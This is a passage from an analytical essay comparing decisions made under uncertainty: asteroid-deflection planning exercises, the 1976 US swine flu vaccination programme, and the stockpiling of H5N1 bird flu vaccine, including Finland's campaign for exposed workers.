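The flyby narrowed the possible impact zone to a strip 470 kilometres long across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the asteroid's average diameter to between 147 and 155 metres. According to Cano and colleagues, it cut the uncertainty about the asteroid's size 12-fold and about its mass 6-fold. Emergency planners now knew which countries to prepare, and engineers could compare two ways of making the asteroid miss. Pushing it north meant moving it 7,370 kilometres, but if the push fell short the asteroid could land on crowded parts of Africa or Europe. Pushing it south, the only direction possible with kinetic impactors,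 meant moving it 15,352 kilometres, mostly over less populated areas and ocean.

The asteroid's mass could still be between 2.0 and 7.0 billion kilograms, a 3.5-fold range. The range of diameters allows the volume to vary by only about 17%, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about density. The asteroid could be anything from a loose pile of rubble that is 60% empty space to almost solid rock.

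Buys, Hanner and Barbee (2025), in *Refining Asteroid Mass Uncertainty via Volume, and Bulk Density Constraints*, explain why a fast flyby leaves this gap. Mass is volume times density, so the percentage uncertainties combine as follows:

p(mass) = √(p(volume)² + p(density)²)

A camera on a flyby probe can typically measure the volume of a fairly round asteroid to within 15 to 20%. Knowing that an asteroid is stony, like 2024 PDC25, still leaves its density uncertain by about 26%. Combining that with a 17.5% uncertainty in volume gives 31% for mass, and even a perfect camera would only reduce this to 26%. For a dark, carbon-rich asteroid the figure is 52%. Instruments that measure heat might reduce the uncertainty for a stony asteroid to about 23%.

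A passing probe can also measure an asteroid's mass from how much the asteroid's gravity bends the probe's path, but this works poorly for small bodies. A rendezvous probe stays long enough to measure the mass precisely.

### Why the mass matters

As with 2024 YR4, a kinetic impactor has to make the asteroid miss without breaking it up. If the change in speed is again limited to a tenth of escape velocity, the heaviest version of 2024 PDC25 could safely absorb about six times as much momentum as the lightest. An impactor small enough to keep the lightest version intact would change the heaviest version's speed by less than a third as much, which might not be enough to make it miss. One sized for the heaviest version could break up the lightest, leaving large pieces on course for the Earth.

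Even if planners knew the asteroid's exact mass, they would not know how it would respond to a collision. Debris thrown back from the crater adds to the push by an amount that depends on the asteroid's composition and strength. The flyby could not measure this extra push. In some of their calculations, the planners allowed for the uncertainty by lowering the limit from 10% of escape velocity to 4%, which requires more, smaller impactors. They estimated that kinetic deflection would take four to seven spacecraft, plus a rendezvous probe to measure the mass and check the results.

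### Approving construction before the probe reported

The exercise assumed that governments approved construction of the rendezvous probe and the deflection craft at the end of September 2026, more than 18 months before the flyby. Yet one of the facts that guided the exercise, according to Cano and colleagues, was that nobody could select the best deflection method before the flyby probe arrived. Engineers therefore had to design spacecraft that could adapt to whatever the probes found.

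The planners hurried because a push works best when the asteroid is closest to the Sun, and they wanted to use the first good opportunity after the rendezvous probe arrived, in October 2032. Impact was also certain by September 2026, so builders no longer risked preparing for a false alarm, though they could still spend money on the wrong kind of spacecraft. The flyby still had some value, because SMPAG had yet to choose a direction and a method in April 2028. But it came too late to inform the decision to start building, one of the most expensive in the programme.

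The planners also compared two schedules for the kinetic impactors. In the primary plan, a first batch launches before the rendezvous probe reaches the asteroid in summer 2032, and strikes about four months after the probe arrives. Engineers make these impactors light enough not to break the weakest plausible asteroid. They launch a second batch once they know the asteroid's mass. In the backup plan, they build all the impactors after measuring the mass and launch them more than two years after the probe arrives.

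On this measure, building the impactors early worked about as well as waiting. Waiting made the push later and less effective, but it let engineers match the impactors to the real asteroid instead of the worst case.

The main advantage of the primary plan is probably the chance to try again. After October 2032, the next good opportunities to push the asteroid are in December 2034, January 2037 and March 2039, and an impactor launched under the backup plan would probably be in time for only the last two. The first strike would also show how the asteroid responds to being hit, which cannot be learned from a probe's observations. The published comparison does not cover how the plans would perform if spacecraft failed. In a 2019 exercise, only three of six kinetic impactors reached their target. Unless launches are much more reliable than that, the equal performance of the two plans is a weak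 argument for delaying construction.

### Would anyone pay for a probe?

SMPAG can recommend a design study, but governments have to fund it. NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency explored that problem in April 2024 with about 95 participants from American agencies and their foreign partners. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* (2024) describes an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on 12 July 2038. It was most likely 100 to 320 metres across, but could have been as large as 800 metres. Astronomers would not be able to observe it again for seven months.

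On the second day, senior leaders considered three courses of action:

| Course of action | Timing | Estimated lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for new telescope observations | November 2024 | None given |
| Start a US-led flyby probe now, and encourage other countries to build their own | Launch in November 2025, or September 2027 as a fallback | $200–400 million |
| Start a rendezvous probe now | Could add equipment to deflect the asteroid, with that decision left for later | $800 million–$1 billion, plus $200–300 million for deflection |

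According to NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024), the leaders favoured the flyby and the rendezvous probe, and no participant opposed a reconnaissance mission. Telescopes would narrow down where the asteroid might hit but leave its size and mass highly uncertain, and these determined both the damage and the effort needed to prevent it. Participants also wanted to keep as many responses open as possible.

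They did not expect to get one quickly. Senior American leaders predicted that Congress would probably not pay until the chance of impact reached 100%. "I know what I would prefer," one participant wrote, "but Congress will tell us to wait." NASA's leaders said they would begin studies of both probes and look for existing spacecraft to divert, such as Lucy, which is touring asteroids. Even the money for studies would have to come from other projects.

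Waiting seven months would have ruled out the November 2025 launch and left 34 months to prepare for September 2027, slightly less than the usual three years. According to NASA's handout on mission options, the next launch date for a flyby was May 2029, with arrival in January 2031 instead of July 2028. Waiting also might not have settled the matter, since specialists warned that the November observations might still leave the impact probability somewhere between zero and 100%.

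Delay affected some deflection options more than others. One or two kinetic impactors would be enough for an asteroid of median mass whether they launched in 2027 or 2032, and a much heavier one would need seven in either year. Ion-beam spacecraft push slowly and need years to work, so the number required at median mass rose from three for a 2026 launch to 11 for a 2029 launch. A delay would therefore have put early information and ion-beam deflection, the gentlest method, at risk well before it put kinetic impact at risk.

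The two exercises differ on when governments would fund a response. The SMPAG exercise assumed that they would fund design work at a 10% chance of impact, while American officials in the other exercise doubted that Congress would fund a probe at 72%. But every decision to build in the SMPAG exercise came after impact was certain, which is when the officials expected Congress to pay. The disagreement is therefore limited to funding the design phase, which NASA might be able to cover from its existing budget.

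However, the senior leaders were not clearly offered that choice. The courses of action came with lifetime costs, so a modest first payment looked like a commitment of hundreds of millions of dollars. The leaders asked how the costs would be spread over time, and NASA's report recommends working out how much an agency must spend to keep each option available and when it could stop. Without those figures, officials cannot easily persuade legislators who want certainty to support a staged response.

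### Nuclear devices and follow-through

A government's need for reconnaissance depends partly on which deflection method it will accept. Barbee and Koschny (2023), in *PDC 2023 simulated impact threat scenario*, calculated how many large rockets various methods would need to deflect another imaginary asteroid of very uncertain size.

| Asteroid's diameter | Kinetic impactors | Nuclear devices |
|---|---|---|
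| 290 metres (5th percentile) | 4 to 9 launches | 1 launch |
| 617 metres (median) | 39 to 85 launches | 1 launch |
| 1,539 metres (95th percentile) | 565 to 1,256 launches | 1 or 2 launches |

On the simulated date of 23 October 2024 in that exercise, SMPAG recommended developing the nuclear option. The analysts' example flyby would launch the same day and arrive 13 months later. The recommendation makes sense because a nuclear device could deflect the asteroid at almost any size in the range. The flyby is far more valuable to a government that hopes to avoid nuclear weapons than to one that has already decided to use them, because learning the asteroid's mass might show that a few kinetic impactors would be enough.

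Ion beams offer another way to avoid them. Chodas, Brophy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ion-Beam Deflection Missions for the 2024 PDC25 Scenario* that the beam's steady push cannot break the asteroid apart, so an error about its mass is less dangerous. But no one has yet used the method on an asteroid. Deflecting 2024 PDC25 this way would have taken two to five spacecraft, depending on the direction and distance, while one spacecraft carrying several nuclear devices would have been enough.

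*2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes the situation near the end of the 2019 exercise. Countries had left their nuclear devices on the ground because of "widespread controversy that was not resolved in time", and relied on kinetic impactors instead. The first impact accidentally broke the asteroid, leaving a piece 50 to 80 metres across still heading for the Earth.

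This happened even though the purpose-built probe, which failed on the way, was not the only source of reconnaissance. A spacecraft diverted from another mission had surveyed the asteroid before the impactors arrived. Better information about a target does not guarantee that a collision will go as planned.

Despite the controversy, planners drew up emergency missions to shatter the remaining piece with a 300-kiloton nuclear device, which they thought would probably prevent any significant damage on Earth. But the countries now had five to 11 months to prepare a launch, when an interplanetary mission normally takes years, and the device would arrive only two to four months before the piece reached Earth. Governments may become more willing to act as a disaster approaches, when they have fewer chances to succeed.

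An exercise is weak evidence of what real governments would do, since nobody in it faces real voters or a real asteroid. Still, the objections to nuclear devices came up again in 2024, and even designing such a controversial response has political drawbacks. When a participant in the American exercise suggested a test flight with a dummy device, a State Department official replied that developing the capability in advance was unwise because it could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. SMPAG's list of design studies for 2024 PDC25 also left out nuclear devices, although by April 2028 in the scenario they were one of the three methods under consideration.

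### A probe ready before the warning

Agencies could avoid much of the delay by having a flyby probe ready, or nearly ready, before they discover a threatening asteroid. In the April 2024 exercise, a probe available at once could have launched in August 2024 and passed the asteroid in January 2026, two and a half years earlier than one built on the normal schedule. Its results would have arrived 20 months before the first launch date for a kinetic impactor, leaving some time to adjust the impactor's design. The 2023 exercise assumed nearly this level of readiness, allowing only 15 months to prepare a flyby probe.

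No space agency appears to have such a probe in late 2026. The closest one under construction is Ramses, a European and Japanese spacecraft that will meet the asteroid Apophis in 2029. Engineers switched it on for the first time in September, and ESA (2026) expects it to launch less than three and a half years after the contract was signed. In July, the agency acknowledged in *ESA seeks novel concepts for a fast asteroid reconnaissance mission* (2026) that even this pace could be too slow to reach a threatening asteroid in time. ESA wants a small probe that engineers could build in a few months, with a demonstration version by 2030, according to Spider's Web's *Europa chce sondy na czarną godzinę. Ma nas uratować* (2026).

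The US National Academies recommended a rapid flyby demonstration in 2022. Chabot (2024) was still arguing for it in *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense*. In May 2026 the company Advanced Space (2026) announced that it had completed a feasibility study of a fast flyby spacecraft, and called the lack of one a "critical gap". It is unclear whether NASA has money to build the demonstration mission.

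A standing probe could be kept on Earth until it was needed. In *Rapid-Response Reconnaissance Architecture Design for Planetary Defense with Nested Trajectory Optimization*, Wilmer, Atchison and Holzinger (2026) calculated a 99.9% success rate for a single spacecraft launched from Earth, and found that relying only on craft already stationed in space reduced performance. A probe on the ground should also be easier to maintain, though the agency would need a rocket available at short notice.

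Funding a standing probe may be the harder problem, because an agency would have to pay for it before any particular asteroid looked dangerous. American officials doubted that Congress would fund one even at a 72% chance of impact. But the same probe could respond to whichever threat came first, and its supporters could present it as an ordinary technology mission with a fixed budget. ESA's proposed demonstration takes that approach, but a successful test flight would use up the probe, so the agency would still need to pay for another to keep in reserve.

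## The 1976 swine flu vaccine and the choice between stockpiling and vaccinating

American officials in the asteroid exercises feared that Congress would refuse to pay for preparations until disaster was certain. In 1976 the United States government made the opposite mistake by committing to mass vaccination too early. Six weeks after a laboratory identified a new influenza virus in a few soldiers, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to make vaccine for the whole population and inject it as soon as possible. Officials could have made the vaccine while waiting to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. The next health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to review the programme. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), their report, reconstructs the decision from files and interviews.

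### The warning from Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza at the camp was the Victoria strain, which was already common. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that four cases, including the dead man's, were swine flu.

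Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases, but blood tests suggested that the virus had infected far more recruits. Neustadt and Fineberg put the number at up to 500, while *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at more than 200. The camp held about 19,000 people, roughly a third of them recruits, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006).

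The virus was clearly passing from person to person, and it resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. Many experts believed that a pandemic followed whenever a virus with such unfamiliar surface proteins appeared, as in 1957 and 1968, and that the next pandemic was due within a few years. Both beliefs were based on very few past pandemics.

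Other evidence was reassuring. By March, investigators had found no spread among civilians near Fort Dix, at other army bases or abroad, and the Victoria strain had displaced the new virus at Fort Dix. Most cases were mild. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that nobody at the decisive advisory meeting equated the new virus's potential with that of the 1918 virus.

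### Probabilities that nobody stated

At that meeting, on 10 March, the CDC's outside advisers on immunization agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them put the chance between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. They kept these figures to themselves at the time because they regarded them as personal judgement and not science, but they gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg two years later.

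The figures also didn't account for severity. An adviser who saw a 10% chance of a pandemic and a 5% chance that any pandemic would be as deadly as 1918's would have put the chance of another 1918 at one in 200. More senior officials never saw such a calculation. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that it must be above zero and that this was enough to require action. He wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

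### Two decisions with one deadline

Part of the decision was urgent. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next winter's supply. Sencer and Millar explain that the roosters would normally have gone to slaughter at this point, and the industry then could not have resumed production for several months.

The decision to vaccinate had no such deadline, since nobody could begin injections before the summer. But Sencer's memorandum of 13 March presented manufacture and mass vaccination as a single "go or no go" choice, to be made within about two weeks. A White House aide, James Cavanaugh, asked whether the government could order the vaccine first and decide later how to distribute it. Someone at the health department told him that air travel would spread the virus too quickly for that. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled thinking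 "So why decide twice?", because he saw no reason to create an extra decision for a busy president.

On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, although one person there later regretted not saying that injection should wait for proof of a real threat. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and by 15 April he had signed a law providing $135 million.

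Sencer's budget allotted $100 million to the vaccine itself, so storing it instead of administering it would have saved at most a quarter of the total. In an asteroid mission, an agency hopes to put off construction because it is the expensive stage. Vaccination was cheap by comparison, but it was worth putting off because it meant injecting a new product into about 200 million people.

### Proposals to store the vaccine

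At the 10 March meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked at what point in the progress of the disease and of the preparations the government would switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, but nobody answered him. In April he wrote to Sencer that it was prudent to make vaccine and plan its use, but that injections should wait for another outbreak. He thought there was time to be cautious if no significant outbreak had occurred by September.

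Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, made a similar case in public on 2 April. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had stood beside Ford at the announcement, but in June he changed his position and also argued for storage. By then the southern hemisphere was entering its influenza season with no sign of the virus. Sabin wanted an active stockpile, with trained local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. Other governments took a middle course. Britain, for example, vaccinated high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile.

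The CDC objected to stockpiling mainly because vaccination would take too long once a pandemic strain appeared. In June its officials told the advisers that such a strain could become widespread less than two months after it was found causing illness. Most vaccination campaigns would take two to three months, and each person would need another two weeks to develop immunity. According to the minutes, there was "no rational basis for a general 'stockpiling concept'". State officials added that their plans were too far along to change.

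Fear of blame also weighed against stockpiling. Before the decision, a senior federal health official warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine was in storage, the public would hear that "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator" and conclude that the government had done nothing.

### Was storage too slow?

The CDC's figures allow a rough test. Suppose the virus becomes widespread eight weeks after the outbreak that triggers vaccination. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, so only injections given in the first six weeks protect people by then. The table assumes that vaccination proceeds at a steady pace and that the vaccine is already in bottles.

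| Time needed to vaccinate everyone in the target group | Share immune by week 8 if injections start at once | Share immune by week 8 if they start after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 100% | 67% |
| 9 weeks | 67% | 44% |
| 13 weeks | 46% | 31% |

The objectors were therefore right that storage would probably leave many people unprotected, but this was not a reason to rule it out, because protecting a third to two-thirds of the target group is a large benefit. Injections after the eighth week would also help, because some people would not yet have been exposed to the virus and influenza can return in waves. Alexander pointed out that there had been a longer warning before the first severe wave in 1918. Sencer and Millar themselves note that an outbreak at Fort Riley that April preceded widespread outbreaks by several months.

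Health departments may not have been able to work at the pace the table assumes. One state commissioner said that six weeks would have been enough for his state to vaccinate everyone it was ever going to reach, but the programme was much slower in practice. In the second week of November, at the height of the campaign, it vaccinated 6.4 million people. Six weeks at that rate would cover 38 million, or about a quarter of the adults for whom the government was buying vaccine.

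As Neustadt and Fineberg argue, a visible epidemic would have brought more volunteers and more willing patients, but nobody had tested how many. The country also had little experience of preparing early, since planning before 1976 mostly began after a new virus had appeared, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

Vaccinating at once would also have left most people unprotected if the virus had returned early in the autumn. Officials hoped to start vaccinating in July and finish by about November. On 25 March, a scientist from Merck, a manufacturer, had warned that the industry could not make 200 million doses by autumn, and by September the companies expected to deliver only 109 million by 1 December. Field trials in the spring showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, whom Sabin considered the main spreaders of influenza. When officials settled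 on two doses of a gentler vaccine for children, there was enough for about one child in twelve.

### Storage by accident, then vaccination

The government unintentionally stockpiled vaccine over the summer. In June the manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the programme because they feared the cost of handling huge numbers of claims and lawsuits, even baseless ones. The manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine until someone insured them, and by late July 100 million doses were stored in vats.

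Congress was in no hurry to help until a mysterious and deadly illness struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days swine flu was a suspected cause. Laboratory tests had ruled it out by 5 August, but the legislation had momentum, and Ford signed it on 12 August. The law directed claims arising from the programme to the federal government, which could try to recover the money from others. It took effect on 1 October, so nobody received an injection before then.

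By that date the southern winter was over and Alexander's September deadline had passed without another outbreak. The government had lost nothing by waiting, so it could have reconsidered with almost no disadvantage, but it started vaccinating. By 16 December the programme had reached more than 40 million people, twice as many as had ever been vaccinated against influenza in one season. Coverage varied widely. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while New York City, where officials had drawn up plans but were waiting for signs of a pandemic before acting on them, had one of the lowest rates, at roughly 10%.

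In late November doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated during the previous month. Officials could not state the risk on the consent form until they had measured it, and there was no epidemic to justify continuing in the meantime. They suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

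By January 1977, the estimated risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome was 11 times higher with vaccination than without. The estimated rates were about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per two million, which imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and nearly all of the few people who caught swine flu that winter got it from pigs.

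### Why officials did not reconsider

Neustadt and Fineberg list "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's main failings. They argue that officials should have separated the deadline for manufacture from the decision to inject, and written down the assumptions behind each for later checking. Sencer could also have tied injection to a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

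At a meeting on 19 July, Ford asked his health officials whether any of their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, said that none had, and that a pandemic was still possible but its probability was still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but nobody had stated an estimate that could be lowered. If the advisers had told Ford 10% in March and 2% in July, he would at least have had a reason to ask whether the plan still made sense.

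After the programme ended, Congress's audit agency recommended that the health department set fixed points for re-evaluating programmes based on thin evidence. Sencer replied that officials had already re-evaluated this one in June, July and December. This was fair for June, when the advisers openly debated storing the vaccine. But by then the states had planned for immediate vaccination, and their reluctance to change those plans helped decide the vote. Stopping would have been easier if the plans had included a way to do so from March.

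Sencer, who had directed the CDC, and Millar, who had managed the programme, were still defending it 30 years later. They argue that when people could die, it is better to err by doing too much than too little. They also put the direct cost at less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but stockpiling it would have required most of the same spending. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserves "serious question and debate". Kilbourne concedes less in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, where he defends his "unyielding position" in favour of immediate vaccination as based on the science available in an unprecedented situation.

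### If the virus had spread

Suppose that a pandemic as deadly as that of 1957, which killed more than 60,000 Americans, had begun in late December 1976. If the deaths had fallen evenly across the population, about 11,300 of the 40 million people already vaccinated would have died without the vaccine. Experts thought influenza vaccines were 60 to 80% effective. At 70%, vaccinating these people early would have saved about 7,900 lives. If the vaccine had been stockpiled instead and had protected only half of them in time, about 3,900 more would have died.

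That loss has to be weighed against the roughly 20 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome that stockpiling would have avoided if no pandemic came. Vaccinating early would have meant fewer expected deaths than stockpiling if the chance of such a pandemic that winter was above about 0.5%. Most of the advisers' private estimates in March were well above that. By October, about eight months after the Fort Dix cases and with no further outbreak, the chance may have been below 0.5%, but nobody had estimated it.

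This calculation favours early injection because it leaves out the hundreds of people who were paralysed and survived, the damage to the CDC's reputation, and the harm to work on other diseases. One CDC official blamed the programme for a rise in measles. Officials also did not know in October how common rare side effects would be. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that all-out action was a mistake without a manifest danger.

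Stockpiling would also have kept the vaccine available for longer. Most experts believed an injection protected people for only about a year, so those vaccinated in autumn 1976 would have had little protection against a pandemic in 1978. Stored doses could still have worked then if they had remained potent and the virus had not changed too much.

But the vaccine in the vats that summer was not ready for an emergency. Workers needed weeks to bottle and distribute it, and the companies would not have released it without the August law. If those steps had taken the first four weeks of an outbreak, a nine-week vaccination campaign would have protected only about a fifth of its target group by week eight. To preserve most of the benefit, the government would have had to bottle the vaccine, settle liability and train local teams before it knew whether it would need the vaccine.

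## Vaccine and drug stockpiles against bird flu

The warning about the H5N1 strain of bird flu has lasted more than two decades, while the swine flu warning of 1976 lasted less than a year. H5N1 killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997, reappeared in 2003 and has infected people almost every year since, most of them in close contact with sick birds. Herriman (2026) reports a worldwide total of 1,005 human cases in 25 countries from 2003 to early October 2026, in *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam*. The virus has never spread steadily from person to person, which it would have to do to cause a pandemic.

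Decisive information about H5N1 may come only after a pandemic has begun, whereas astronomers can expect enough observations to settle whether an asteroid will hit. The virus keeps mutating and infecting new species, so a quiet year is weak evidence about the next one. Governments have therefore hedged repeatedly, buying vaccines and drugs and replacing them as they age.

### The threat in late 2026

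The virus is spreading widely among animals. WOAH's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) counts 7,860 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu in wild birds in the year to September 2026, up from 1,927 the year before. H5N1 has also infected dairy cattle in the United States since 2024.

Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) quotes a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) count of 76 human cases in the United States since April 2024. Of these people, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry farms. Five of the cases occurred in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026. One of the five was a dairy worker whose death was the first reported after exposure to infected cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) records three American deaths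 in all and no spread between people.

All three health agencies rate the risk to the general public as low. For people who work with infected animals, WHO rates it low to moderate and the CDC moderate to high. None of these ratings gives the probability of a pandemic, which a government needs in order to decide how much vaccine to store.

### How a vaccine stockpile works

The United States set up its national stockpile in 2005 to protect 20 million essential workers. Everyone else would wait for a vaccine made after a pandemic began. The agency in charge, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), aimed for enough factory capacity to supply the whole population within six months, according to an archived BARDA page.

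The stockpile holds vaccine at several stages of completion, according to a BARDA request for proposals. It includes seed stocks, which are virus samples from which manufacturers can start production; bulk antigen, the viral material that provokes an immune response, stored in large batches; and adjuvant, a separate ingredient that strengthens the response. Some of the antigen and adjuvant is already in its final containers. BARDA updates the seed stocks continuously but makes bulk or finished vaccine only "as funding allows", according to slides on the website of the FDA, the American drug regulator.

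Finished doses are the quickest to use, but they may not last long. PoultryMed's *Finland* (2024) reports that 20,000 doses supplied to Finland that summer were valid only until the end of September. Bulk antigen can last much longer. *Safety and immunogenicity of influenza A(H5N1) vaccine stored up to twelve years* (2018) found that antigen from the American stockpile could still provoke an immune response when mixed with adjuvant.

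Hardly anyone has immunity to H5 viruses, so each person needs two doses. Adjuvant greatly reduces the amount of antigen each dose needs. The first H5N1 vaccine licensed in the United States used 90 micrograms of antigen per dose without adjuvant, while two adjuvanted vaccines that Finland later gave to laboratory workers and vets used 3.75 and 7.5 micrograms. Adjuvant also remains useful when the virus changes, because it is not specific to one strain. In 2024 BARDA gave the manufacturer CSL Seqirus $121.4 million for general pandemic preparedness and more adjuvant for storage, according to ASPR, BARDA's parent agency.

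BARDA also ordered about 4.8 million doses matched to the circulating virus, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't, CSL Seqirus in Avian Flu Vaccine Supply Pact*. They would cover 2.4 million people, or 12% of the original target.

### What happens when the virus changes

A stored vaccine can become less useful even if it remains chemically sound, because the virus evolves away from the strain used to make the vaccine. Researchers measure this by testing whether antibodies in vaccinated people's blood act against newer viruses. They count people as seroprotected if their antibody levels exceed a threshold thought to indicate protection.

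*Influenza A(H5N8) vaccine induces humoral and cell-mediated immunity* (Liedes, Reinholm and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the vaccine that Finland bought, which is based on a virus found in Astrakhan, Russia, in 2020. It also reviews earlier work on vaccines made from strains of the mid-2000s. One of the two laboratory tests in the table measures whether antibodies stop the virus from binding to red blood cells, and the other measures whether they stop it from infecting cells.

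| Vaccine | Virus tested | Seroprotected, binding test | Seroprotected, infection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrakhan 2020, two doses | Same strain | 97% | 83% |
| Astrakhan 2020, two doses | Texas dairy worker, 2024 | 97% | Not tested |
| Astrakhan 2020, two doses | Finnish farmed fox, 2023 | Not tested | 93% |
| Indonesia 2005, two doses | Astrakhan 2020 | 64% | 77% |
| Vietnam 2004, three doses | Astrakhan 2020 | 60% | 95% |

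The newer vaccine therefore appears to be a good match for recent viruses, and vaccines 15 years out of date still produced a useful response. But the results for the newer vaccine come from only 30 people, 27% of whom already met the threshold for the fox virus before vaccination. Antibody levels are also indirect evidence of protection, since nobody has measured how well any of these vaccines prevents H5N1 illness. In ferrets, the Astrakhan vaccine produced no detectable response to a 2021 virus from Ghana, although the vaccine strain and that virus belong to the same branch of the H5 family.

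An old vaccine may be more useful as a first dose before a newer vaccine. Liedes and colleagues also tested nine laboratory workers who had received H5 vaccines between 2009 and 2018. After one dose of the new vaccine, all nine were seroprotected, compared with 47% to 73% of people who had never had an H5 vaccine, depending on the test.

Vaccinating people years in advance could save time in a pandemic, because they would then need only one dose instead of two. On the CDC's 1976 timetable, a nine-week campaign that started at once would protect two-thirds of its target group before the virus became widespread if one dose was enough, but only a third if everyone needed a second dose three weeks after the first.

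However, vaccinating people in advance is irreversible. The 1976 programme showed that a rare side effect may not emerge until after millions of injections. Offering a first dose to a few thousand people at high risk exposes far fewer people to that danger.

### What a usable dose costs each year

According to an archived BARDA page, the health department had spent $1 billion on H5N1 vaccine stockpiles by about the end of 2008, and they held enough for just over 11 million people. At two doses each, that is about 22 million doses, or $45 per dose and $91 per person. The annual cost depends on how long the vaccine remains usable.

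| Usable life | Cost per dose per year | Cost per person per year | Annual cost of covering 20 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $15.15 | $30.30 | $606 million |
| 5 years | $9.09 | $18.18 | $364 million |
| 12 years | $3.79 | $7.58 | $152 million |

The table attributes the whole $1 billion to these doses, although some of it paid for developing and licensing the first vaccine. It leaves out the costs of storage, later testing and giving the injections. It uses the prices of the time, which would be about 50% higher today, and doesn't account for the antigen that adjuvant can save.

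To judge whether this is good value, suppose an H5N1 pandemic would kill one in 1,000 unvaccinated people, a rate between those of the 1957 and 1918 pandemics in the United States. Suppose also the stored vaccine protects 60% of recipients and the government values each life saved at $10 million. The vaccine is then worth $6,000 per recipient in a pandemic. If it lasts 12 years, it pays for itself when the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.13% a year. If it lasts five years, the threshold is 0.3% a year.

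More than 20 years without a bird flu pandemic does not show that the annual chance is below 1%, because even at 1% the odds of seeing no pandemic in 23 years would be about 79%. The threshold for a 12-year vaccine depends heavily on how many people take it. If only 8.6% did, the threshold would rise from 0.13% to about 1.5% a year.

### Finland's vaccination of exposed workers

Finland was the first country to offer H5 vaccine to workers exposed to infected animals. In 2024, 8.6% of its target group received a first dose, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026). Only 7.5% received both doses.

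In 2023 bird flu spread from wild birds to 71 Finnish fur farms, and the authorities ordered the culling of about 500,000 animals. According to Lindh (2026), veterinarians recorded 500 events in which people were exposed, and laboratories ran more than 400 tests but found no human infections. Finland decided that year to prepare to buy vaccine, but European regulators did not approve it until June 2024. By then, Finland had found only one infected wild bird in 2024, according to *One health, many interpretations*. The health institute told people to get a first injection in August so that they could have the second before the batch expired.

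Officials most wanted to reach fur farmers, who were among the least willing to be vaccinated. Aaltonen (2025) says that many fur farms are in an area with some resistance to vaccination of any kind. The cull had also damaged the industry's trust in national authorities, according to PoultryMed's *Why Europe's First Avian Influenza Vaccination Campaign Stalled?*, which summarizes an interview study. Farmers still trusted local doctors and occupational nurses, which suggests that a campaign led by these clinicians might have done better. Farmers also had some reason to doubt they needed a vaccine, since nobody in Finland had caught the virus.

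The campaign prevented no known infections, but it was small and revealed a delivery problem while there was still time to fix it. Finland offered the vaccine again in spring 2025. Western Uusimaa Wellbeing Services County's *Avian Influenza Vaccinations for At-Risk Individuals (March–May 2025)* (2025) lists farmers' families and close contacts of anyone suspected of having bird flu among the eligible groups. The 8.6% is better evidence about whether governments can vaccinate farm workers before a pandemic, when doing so might prevent the first human cases, than about demand during one, which would probably be much higher.

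ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026) surveyed 30 European countries, of which 27 replied. Only five had started vaccinating people, and one of those, the Netherlands, had offered the vaccine just to laboratory staff. ECDC recommends that countries set triggers based on defined scenarios and test their delivery arrangements.

### Europe's reserved doses

Finland's vaccine came from a joint contract that 15 European countries made with Seqirus in June 2024. They secured 665,000 doses, with an option to buy up to 40 million more over a maximum of four years. Each country decides how much to order.

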